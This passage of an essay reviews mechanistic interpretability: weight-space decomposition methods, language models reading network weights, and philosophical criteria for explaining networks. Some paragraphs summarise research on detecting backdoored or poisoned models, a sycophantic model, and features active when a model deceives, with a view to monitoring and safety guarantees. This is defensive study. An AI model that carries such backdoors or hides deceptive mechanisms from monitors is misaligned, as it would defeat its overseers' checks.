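The search matters because unnecessary components should be removable in any combination. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so under a weaker test both would count as unnecessary. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. The same rule discourages decompositions with many narrow copies of one mechanism, only one of which is marked as important at a time, because switching the other copies back on would make the output far too large.

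Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding and unembedding tables. They allowed 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 stayed in use, and the model needed an average of 205 per token. When they gave VPD eight times as much capacity, the number of components in use barely changed, whereas the number of transcoder features kept growing with capacity.

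| Weights in use | Prediction error | Share of the original training needed to reach this error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant components at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The last row is the real test of a short explanation, and the decomposed model does no better on it than the original did after 12% of its training. The match also gets much worse when the search for damaging combinations runs longer. The difference D was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues call their result "clearly not at all robust" to the longer search, though they say complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

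Some of the components have clear roles. In the second attention layer, two components interact strongly when one token directly follows another and more weakly at greater distances. Together they make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while removing other components of the same kind had little effect. Treating each attention head as a unit would have divided this mechanism among several units.

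Other components seem to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether v · x is strongly positive or strongly negative. With few active parts, VPD reproduces the model better than transcoders do when each method uses its usual training objective, but not when both use the same objective.

Bushnaq and colleagues label the components only after VPD has fixed them. They look at the texts on which a component is important and describe what those texts have in common, such as the word "it" or a list of conjunctions. These labels can be wrong; the automatic ones missed that two components respond mainly to tokens just after the start of a text. But the hope of finding a neatly named component can't have influenced u and v, so a good match between the label and the weights is more informative than it would be for hand-picked units.

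Later versions reintroduce human choices or activations at an earlier stage. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-block transformer that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation that decomposing the whole model had taken. A person has to choose the category "CSS" before the decomposition starts. *Weights Read and Write Features* ties the components to activations again to handle larger models.

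### Sparse, bilinear and singular-vector methods

Researchers can also train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, the parts are the model's own nodes, and circuits are much smaller than in ordinary models. But to find a circuit, researchers must choose a task, such as closing a bracket, and run the model on examples of it. This choice matters a lot, because in Drori's nonsense task the same procedure produced a circuit for a rule the model had never learned.

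Bilinear layers remove the ReLU step that makes ordinary networks hard to analyse from weights alone. Michael Pearce and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums, (w · x)(v · x), so any weighted combination of the units has the form

xᵀBx = λ₁(q₁ · x)² + λ₂(q₂ · x)² + …

The table B comes from the weights and has one entry for every pair of inputs. Its eigenvectors q show which input patterns raise or lower the output, and each eigenvalue λ shows by how much. If the output is 2x₁x₂, the formula gives ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)². The output is high when both inputs are large with the same sign and low when their signs differ.

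This is an exact account of a layer, including the interactions between inputs that a table with one entry per token can't express. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, B has 307,720 independent entries. Pearce and colleagues found that a few eigenvectors often account for most of what matters, in image classifiers and in a small language model. Two stacked layers, however, involve products of four pixel values, with about 16 billion possible combinations. The analysis also needs an output to explain. In a digit classifier, people have already named the outputs, such as "5". In the middle of a network, the researcher has to choose a direction, perhaps with a sparse autoencoder, which makes the analysis depend on activations again.

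*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on an existing network, CLIP. CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it represents both as directions in one shared space. The method takes the table of weights that determines what information an attention head moves and applies singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that needs no images. This writes the table as a sum of σuvᵀ terms, where u is a reading direction, v is a writing direction and σ is the strength of the connection. In the last four layers of one CLIP model, with 16 heads per layer and 64 terms per head, it gives 4,096 terms.

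A singular value decomposition always returns directions at right angles, even if the network's mechanisms are not. Suppose a head has two mechanisms of equal strength, one reading the direction (1, 0) and the other (0.6, 0.8), and each writes to its own output. The decomposition returns one direction halfway between them, (0.89, 0.45), and another at right angles to it. Both resulting components write to both outputs, so neither is one of the mechanisms. VPD can avoid this because its components need not be at right angles and it checks their effect on the final output.

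Gentile and colleagues label a direction by searching a large list for phrases whose directions in CLIP's space add up to it. One direction is labelled 0.31 × "pink red" + 0.16 × "red telephone" + 0.15 × "red and white factors" + 0.15 × "scarlet reds", plus a fifth phrase. The program scores phrases higher if they resemble those it has already chosen, so it isn't surprising that the labels look coherent. Better evidence is that Gentile and colleagues improved classification without further training by strengthening or weakening chosen directions.

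The analysis needs no new data, but the labels depend on CLIP's text encoder, whose training data already paired images with captions containing human names such as "red".

### Language models that read weights

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can tell what a small network does by reading its weights as text. Given 17,253 weights and no tools, it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also recognised networks for Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, and both Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game 12 times out of 12. When the researchers shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

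However, the prompt had already labelled the inputs as standing for the player, moving objects, rewards or obstacles at each position on the board. Goworek and colleagues show that, with these labels, a person can also see a game's layout in a simple heat map of the first layer's weights. They trained networks on three games of their own, and Astra recovered the layouts but missed most of the rules. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to use a separate action.

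Reading the weights went much better with a network that Astra had written itself. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each turned it into a short Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, even without being told about the game. This comes close to decompiling a program, but the network began as one. Trained networks don't start from a written plan, and nearly all their weights are nonzero.

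Size is another limit. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) tested Astra on clinical prediction networks, each with a planted relationship. Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found an interaction between two inputs in only one run out of three. On the smallest networks, Astra's answers stayed almost the same when the researchers reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not the function, so it was reading the function and not just recognizing a familiar pattern of numbers.

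For language models, the results are mixed. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues found that Astra could identify the training language of small character-level models from their middle layers alone. But it failed all four times to pick out a sycophantic model from the weights, and succeeded only with a tool for inspecting attention. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra which of two language models had been poisoned during training to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. It chose correctly in all ten runs, but didn't find the keyword or describe the gibberish. In *WeightBench* (2026), Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi conclude from 42 tasks that the best models can read small networks but can't yet repair language models in this way.

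Training a language model to read weights helps, at least on a tiny scale. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained one to read transformers with about 2,000 parameters. It predicted their outputs with 99% accuracy, but only when ordinary code handled the nonlinear steps and passed the results along. When the language model had to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, a level it could reach while ignoring that block's weights. A version trained to spot harmless defects also detected backdoors it had never seen. When set to catch 94% of standard backdoors, it wrongly flagged 20% of clean models.

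The most telling experiment for the circularity objection swaps the names. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. One had learned CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with four classes of vehicles and six of animals. Claude recognised the set, found the two groups in the output weights and named all ten classes. It took the individual names from the usual order of the classes, explaining in its answer that "the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

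Ahmed then moved the vehicles to other output positions. Claude still found the two groups, but it assumed the usual order of names, and all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong. It read "automobile" and "truck" as "deer" and "horse". Claude did no better on a satellite-image network that was 99.57% accurate. It found a feature for dark green that favoured one output and called that output "frog", when the right answer was "trees". These tests show that a reader can get the relations between units right and the names wrong. They don't rule out that another reader could do better, because Ahmed ran most of them only once, with one model that had no calculator.

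### Does this remove the circle?

Parameter decomposition and singular vectors show that a program can at least find candidate parts before anyone has understood the neurons or interpreted the weights. This breaks the circle because the labels depend on the parts and not the reverse, but the parts still have to be named later.

A reader of the Apollo Research post explained why naming has to come from outside the network. We can't judge whether a classifier that separates A from B is safe unless we know what A and B are, however well we know its weights. The same weights might be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another. To find out, someone has to connect the inputs or outputs to things in the world.

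The weights also don't determine which split is right, because neurons, singular vectors and VPD's components (with Δ included) can all describe them exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues report how easily a language model can tell which text doesn't belong with a component. Choosing a split by that measure, or by how easily its parts can be named, would let labels influence the choice of parts again. A split can be tested without names by removing supposedly unnecessary parts in the most damaging combinations, but VPD has so far passed only a mild version of that test.

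## Does naming a feature explain anything, and where may an explanation stop?

Parts that a program finds in the weights still need names, and a name may only restate the ability we wanted to explain. In Lewis Smith's example, the label "Arabic" left open whether a language model's feature depends only on letters or also on grammar. Persian uses nearly the same alphabet but has a very different grammar, so Persian text could help distinguish the two. A feature that depends only on letters should respond to it strongly, and one that also needs Arabic grammar should respond weakly. We can't predict which will happen from the label alone.

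A feature's name can explain more when we ask why a network made a particular mistake. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss a weakness of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the part of the image that mattered would have shown that CLIP relied on the label, but not why. The researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. Knowing about these neurons makes the mistake unsurprising and lets us predict that other written words will cause similar ones. We don't need to trace the neurons back to the pixels to make that prediction, but we would still need to explain how CLIP recognises a phone or reads a word.

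### The case against a catalogue of features

In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024), Smith argues against the view that a network represents everything it computes with as directions in its activations, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both claims were true, a long enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the network completely. Smith accepts only that networks represent some things as directions, and later added that this amounts to little more than saying that clear examples are easy to find.

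It isn't always clear what counts as a single meaning. "Dog" covers many breeds, and it isn't obvious whether a network should have a feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. A feature's role can also differ from what its dataset examples suggest. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. For many of these features, the strongest examples from a large collection of texts suggested something more specific, so a label based on those examples would have missed the feature's role in the circuit.

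A loop counter, which keeps track of how often a program has repeated a step, is a harder case. If a program multiplies 4 by 3 through repeated addition, the running total goes from 0 to 4, 8 and 12, while the counter goes from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, when the program stops. Smith points out that although the program needs the counter, the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output.

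The counter's value still depends on the input. After one addition, it is 2 whenever the second number is 3, so the description "second number is 3" would perfectly predict when the counter is 2 at that point. But we couldn't learn from it that the counter determines when the program stops. Feature visualizations and dataset examples have the same limitation because they only relate a unit to the input.

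Smith doesn't give a real example of such a counter inside a single pass through a language model. There may be features for "the nth item in a list", but those reflect a position in text the model has already read. The argument is only that, unless a single pass is too shallow for such computations, we have no reason to expect every useful intermediate value to have a label of this kind. That seems right, but it leaves open how common values without such labels are.

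### Rules that a system follows without storing them

Some of what a network can do may not correspond to any feature. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains a distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew in 1982. A system represents something explicitly if it stores and uses a symbol for it. It represents something implicitly if that thing follows logically from what the system stores. For example, a system that stores "all donkeys have ears" and "Eeyore is a donkey" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. A system represents a rule tacitly if it follows the rule because of how it is built, without storing the rule.

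A pocket calculator represents arithmetic tacitly. It turns 2 + 2 into 4 without looking anything up, because engineers designed its circuits to produce the right answers. A calculator that looked up each answer in a stored table of sums would represent those sums explicitly.

Smith uses this distinction to argue that a system can't explicitly represent every rule it follows. Suppose a chess program stores the rule for moving a knight. Some part of the program still has to read the rule and apply it to the board. If that part needs another stored rule about how to apply rules, something has to read and apply that rule too. At some point, a part of the program must follow a rule that it doesn't store. A network might also produce legal knight moves without storing the knight rule at all, through a collection of circuits and shortcuts.

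InceptionV1's curve detectors seem to be an example of this. Their weights are arranged so that they respond to a series of short lines whose angle changes steadily. No known unit represents the fact that a curve is such a series, so someone with a list of labelled units, including lines and curves, would have to look at the weights between them to find it.

Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead. Some variable must record the decision, but perhaps none records the reasons, which lie in the search as a whole.

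People may also imagine stages that don't exist. A female cricket walking towards a singing male seems to need to recognise the song, work out where it comes from and plan a route. Spitzer quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who says the cricket does all three with a single special-purpose system. Its hearing tube is tuned to the songs of its own species, and each burst of song sets off another turn and a short walk. A diagram with separate boxes for "recognise", "locate" and "plan" would therefore be wrong, although it would look convincing.

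Clark doubts that this system contains anything worth calling an internal representation. Spitzer thinks it contains a tacit one, because the cricket's body carries information about how to find a mate and has the function of carrying it. Whether to call this a representation matters less to someone explaining a network than the possibility that there is no separate part to label.

### Is the regress harmless?

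In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title, particularly because Smith considers infinite recursion a fatal problem for features with single meanings. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to ask how the feature understands the concept.

Philosophers call this the homunculus fallacy, after an imaginary little man in the brain who looks at what the eyes take in. He would need eyes and a brain of his own, and so another little man inside him. Smith finds it more defensible to say that a network works mainly with directions, whatever they may mean, but is still sceptical of this view.

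The best reply to the objection predates it and comes from an account of homunculi that Dennett gave in 1978. He quotes the account in *Competition in the brain* (2008) and still thinks it basically right. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions first divides the task among imaginary assistants that remember, compare and evaluate, then divides each assistant's job among less clever assistants, and so on. Eventually the jobs consist of adding, subtracting or picking the larger of two numbers, and the assistants "can be replaced by a machine". This regress is harmless because the jobs get simpler and the chain ends. It would be vicious if each assistant needed the whole ability that it was supposed to explain.

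Networks with ReLU fit the last stage of this account almost literally. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and ReLU picks the larger of two numbers, the sum and zero. But the same is true of networks that nobody understands, so an explanation must also describe the stages that lead down to this arithmetic, each with a definite job that is simpler than the one above it.

The curve detectors pass this test. Finding a long curve is harder than finding a short line, which is harder than finding an edge at one spot. Finding that edge takes little more than a weighted sum of colour values. The version with hand-set weights shows that these simpler tasks are enough to detect curves.

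An unexplained Arabic feature doesn't pass yet, because we don't know what the next stage is. If researchers traced it to letters, it would pass at once, because a table with one entry per token is enough to check for Arabic letters, and adding up the results requires no knowledge of Arabic. If the feature also depends on grammar, the next stage might be features for verb endings or word order, and researchers would have to explain those too. Tracing it to a feature for "Semitic languages" would not be progress, since recognising a family of languages seems no easier than recognising one of them.

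It is not yet known how many features in language models would pass. WeightLens could trace only some of them to tokens, and its descriptions were often incomplete.

Dennett gives no measure of how clever an assistant is, so the test is partly a matter of judgement. The chain has to get simpler as a whole, but not every step has to simplify something. The step from Gemma's feature for "all" back to an earlier feature for the same word may not, but this does no harm because the earlier feature leads straight to tokens.

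The reply is compatible with most of what Smith says, and Smith's own argument about tacit representation comes from Dennett. The reply supports explanation by circuits, which can include the stages below a feature, but not by a catalogue of features, which leaves those stages out.

Smith's review also concludes that functions give representations their meaning and not the other way round, so we should study what a part does to understand what it represents. This fits the loop counter, which makes sense only as part of a program, but it fits the curve detectors less well. Researchers used drawings and photographs to establish that these units respond to curves, and didn't need to know how later layers use them. For units close to the input, it seems reasonable to start with what makes them fire.

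Dennett later decided that he had stopped the regress at least one step too early for brains. He had treated nerve cells as simple machines, but came to think they compete for the energy and raw materials they need. A computer supplies its parts with power however well they work. A unit in an artificial network is a piece of arithmetic with no such needs, so this reason for going one step further doesn't apply to it.

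### How a response arises and what it is about

A chain that ends in arithmetic explains how a unit produces its response, but we may still not know what the response is about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads to other entries, and following the entries alone never reveals what any word means. A learner who already speaks another language might just succeed, much as people decipher ancient scripts by relying on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks that someone without a first language would have no chance.

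An explanation of a car neuron can address how the network computes the neuron's response and what that response has to do with cars. Tracing the response back to the pixels explains only the computation. The trace ends in pixel values, which aren't further labels, but it makes no reference to cars.

A trace to tokens seems to do better, because a reader recognises an ending like "kowski". But the model receives each token only as a number that picks out a row in a table. If we replaced the tokens in the explanation with these numbers, so that a feature responded to tokens 8,101, 22,417 and 35,006, the trace would be just as exact, but nobody could tell that the feature had to do with surnames. The readable version works because the reader already knows the language, as the person deciphering a script does. Egan's *How to think about mental content* makes a comparable distinction in cognitive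 science, between mathematical and cognitive content.

Harnad also proposes a way to avoid defining words only by other words. A system first learns to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input, and names each. It can then define "zebra" as "horse" plus "stripes". Someone who had learned those two names but had never seen a zebra could use the definition to recognise one.

The labels in a circuit can work in the same way. If tests with photographs show that one unit responds to wheels and another to windows, those tests connect the description "windows above wheels" to the world. Without such tests, the description only relates labels to each other, as the Chinese dictionary only defines symbols by other symbols.

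Harnad would say that a horse detector has a purely causal connection to horses, and that it could mean "horse" only if the system also combined names into statements. But he wants to know how symbols could have a meaning for the system itself, not just for the people who interpret them. Someone who labels a neuron is only trying to describe correctly what the neuron's activation correlates with in the world and whether the network uses that activation.

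For this purpose, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three tests from earlier work by Harding. Applied to a wheel detector, they are:

- **Information.** The unit's activation must carry information about whether wheels are present. Suppose half of the photographs show wheels, and the unit is active on 90% of those and on 10% of the others. Whether it is active then carries about 0.53 bits of information about wheels, compared with 1 bit for a perfect detector.
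- **Use.** The network must use this information. If researchers remove it, the network should get worse at tasks that depend on wheels, such as recognising cars.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible to make the network wrong about wheels. If researchers copy the activation from a photograph with wheels into the processing of one without, the network should become more likely to treat the second photograph as if it showed wheels.

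A unit could pass all three of these tests without anyone knowing how it detects wheels. Researchers could also trace the unit's mechanism completely without running any of the tests.

### Where other sciences stop

Explanations in biology usually stop before the most basic level known. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) examine explanations in molecular biology and neuroscience. They define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from starting conditions to an end state. For example, when a nerve cell fires, a change in voltage repels a charged part of a protein in the cell's membrane. That part turns, which opens a channel and lets sodium ions flow into the cell.

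A complete description of a mechanism has no gaps. If we write it as A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity that we can specify, so listing the entities isn't enough. Machamer and colleagues write that pneumonia disappears because of "what the penicillin does", not because of the penicillin itself. By this standard, someone who reports that a model has an Arabic feature has named an entity but no activity.

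The sodium channel also has parts, which have smaller parts. Machamer and colleagues say that descriptions "bottom out" in whatever a scientist or field accepts as fundamental or unproblematic for its purposes. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules, ions and chemical bonds, and leave out quantum mechanics. Some neuroscientists stop at a higher level because they mainly study behaviour. The accepted level can change over time. The philosopher Stuart Glennan took the stricter view that every causal law needs a lower-level mechanism, except the fundamental laws of physics.

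Explanations of neural networks also stop at some level. Researchers treat multiplication and addition as basic, and don't explain how a computer chip carries them out. Someone studying dog-head detectors could reasonably treat curve detectors as basic too, since other researchers have already explained those.

The field's purposes can't be the only standard for where an explanation may stop, because any group of researchers could then declare wheel detection unproblematic. Biologists can leave chemical bonds to chemists because chemists have a good account of them, but there may be no such account of a wheel neuron. Detecting a wheel is also the kind of ability that these researchers set out to explain. They can legitimately stop at a wheel neuron if they want to know why the network confuses cars with buses, but not if they want to know how it recognises objects.

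### Criteria for explaining a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions:

- A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger software system around it. The search that AlphaZero carries out with the help of its network would fall outside it.
- An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to idealisations that are merely convenient for making predictions.
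- A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the process step by step, from cause to effect, without unexplained gaps.
- A *falsifiable* explanation, in the usual sense of the word, is one that some possible observation would contradict.

They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful. It is behaviourally faithful if it predicts the model's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. This second condition requires the activations sᵢ that the explanation gives for each layer i to be close to the model's real activations xᵢ. Suppose one program computes 4 × 3 by repeated addition and another looks it up in a table. The explanation "It adds 4 three times" predicts the right output for both, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the first, because only that program has the intermediate values 4 and 8.

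Matching activations may not be enough to single out one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each model has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. But every exact way of splitting the weights reproduces every layer's activations perfectly, so the formal definition gives no reason to prefer one over another.

For Kästner and Crook, the goal is to describe a system's functional organisation, which they define as "the organized activities of their functionally relevant components". A list of what influenced particular decisions doesn't do this, however long it is. Researchers need to divide the system's behaviour into smaller functions and work out which part performs each one. They can then check the result by rebuilding the system from those parts.

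Kästner and Crook use the curve-detector research as their main example because it includes all of these steps. They also say it made the first five layers of InceptionV1 intelligible. This is generous, since the researchers did not understand about a fifth of the neurons in those layers or the role of many smaller weights.

In their view, an explanation needn't go "all the way down" to individual parameters. Nobody could examine each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters by hand, but researchers can look for patterns that involve many parameters and recur throughout the network, such as families of neurons that detect the same shape in different orientations. On this account, an explanation may stop when it describes the relevant parts and their interactions well enough for researchers to predict how the system will behave in new situations.

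### Four candidates

The table applies these criteria to four candidate explanations of a unit. "Dataset tests" means that researchers have turned the picture into a label and checked the label on new photographs, including altered images and images that activate the unit weakly.

| Criterion | Picture alone | Picture with dataset tests | Labelled circuit | Bare weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to what is really in the network (ontic) | Partly | Partly | Yes for neurons, less clearly for transcoder features | Yes |
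| Gives the steps without gaps (causal-mechanistic) | No | No | Yes, from the units where it starts | Yes |
| Could turn out to be false (falsifiable) | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Not in a useful sense |
| Matches the intermediate activations (explanatorily faithful) | Predicts none | Predicts none | Depends on the circuit, but researchers can measure it | Yes, exactly |
| Shows how the parts work together (functional organisation) | No | No | Yes, for this circuit | No |
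| Divides the task into simpler jobs | No | No | Yes, if it goes back far enough | No |
| Connects the response to things in the world | Only suggests a connection | Yes | Only if researchers have tested the labels | No |

All four candidates concern the network itself, so they are all model-level. The two that include pictures only partly meet the ontic condition. The unit is real, but how the picture looks also depends on the penalty for unnatural images.

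A picture alone is hardly falsifiable. It shows that this image activates the unit strongly, which is true because a program adjusted the image until it did. A viewer who concludes "this is a wheel detector" goes beyond the picture and makes a claim that could be false. Tests on photographs can confirm or refute that claim.

The bare weights are real, complete and exact. If these were the only conditions, the weights would be a perfect explanation as soon as training finished. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this result by requiring an explanation to compress what it describes in a way that helps people understand it. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but usually no easier to understand. The weights don't meet this requirement, and they also fail as an explanation because they don't indicate which of their millions of numbers belong together.

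Only the labelled circuit can meet every condition in the table, but a particular circuit may not. A circuit that starts with "wheel" and "window" units whose labels are untested does not show whether those labels are true or how the network computes the units' responses. An attribution graph that ends in an error node has the kind of gap that Machamer and colleagues would mark as a missing arrow. A circuit extracted for one task may match the model's outputs on that task but have different intermediate activations from the full network.

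### Good enough for what?

A partial or rough explanation may be enough for some purposes, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that we can only interpret a network at some chosen level of precision, and that we also have to choose how to measure precision. Both choices depend on what we want to do. For example, the fallible translations of Claude's activations led researchers to the training examples behind its answers in the wrong language. Once the researchers had found those examples, it no longer mattered whether every sentence in the translations was true.

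In a review, Smith takes a similar view of sparse autoencoders. People still find them useful for exploring a model and finding bugs, though Smith leaves open whether this justifies the resources spent developing them. Smith rejects the hope that they reveal the model's true variables.

Kästner and Crook also see a place for simpler methods. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to a classifier's behaviour to show which aspects of an input influenced a decision. It has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. Finding out how a whole system works takes much more time, money and skill, and may be worthwhile only when a lot is at stake.

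The main objection to this pragmatic view is that promises about safety require more, because testing alone can't support them. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without failing, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. If it handles a million cases a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 daily failures. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tests. Kästner and Crook give the example of an airport weapons scanner with a weakness like CLIP's. Ordinary tests might never include a weapon with a misleading word written on it, but someone who knew how the scanner worked could foresee the problem.

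A partial explanation can't provide a guarantee either. Finding one feature that is active when a model deceives people would show that the model contains something worrying, but to show that it contains nothing worrying, we would need to know that the search had covered everything that could matter. Smith distinguishes these two aims and criticises the plan of listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. This works only if everything dangerous has an explicit representation that people can understand.

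That assumption may be false even for goals. Many animals tend to maximise the number of their surviving descendants through many separate behaviours. Smith points out that no part of the animal needs to represent this goal. A network could likewise pursue a goal through many small mechanisms, each of which looked harmless in a catalogue. Researchers would then have to study how the mechanisms work together. If a network runs inside a system that searches, uses tools or interacts with other models, even a complete account of the network might not be enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that behaviour can depend on how the whole system works, which lies outside mechanistic interpretability as they define it.
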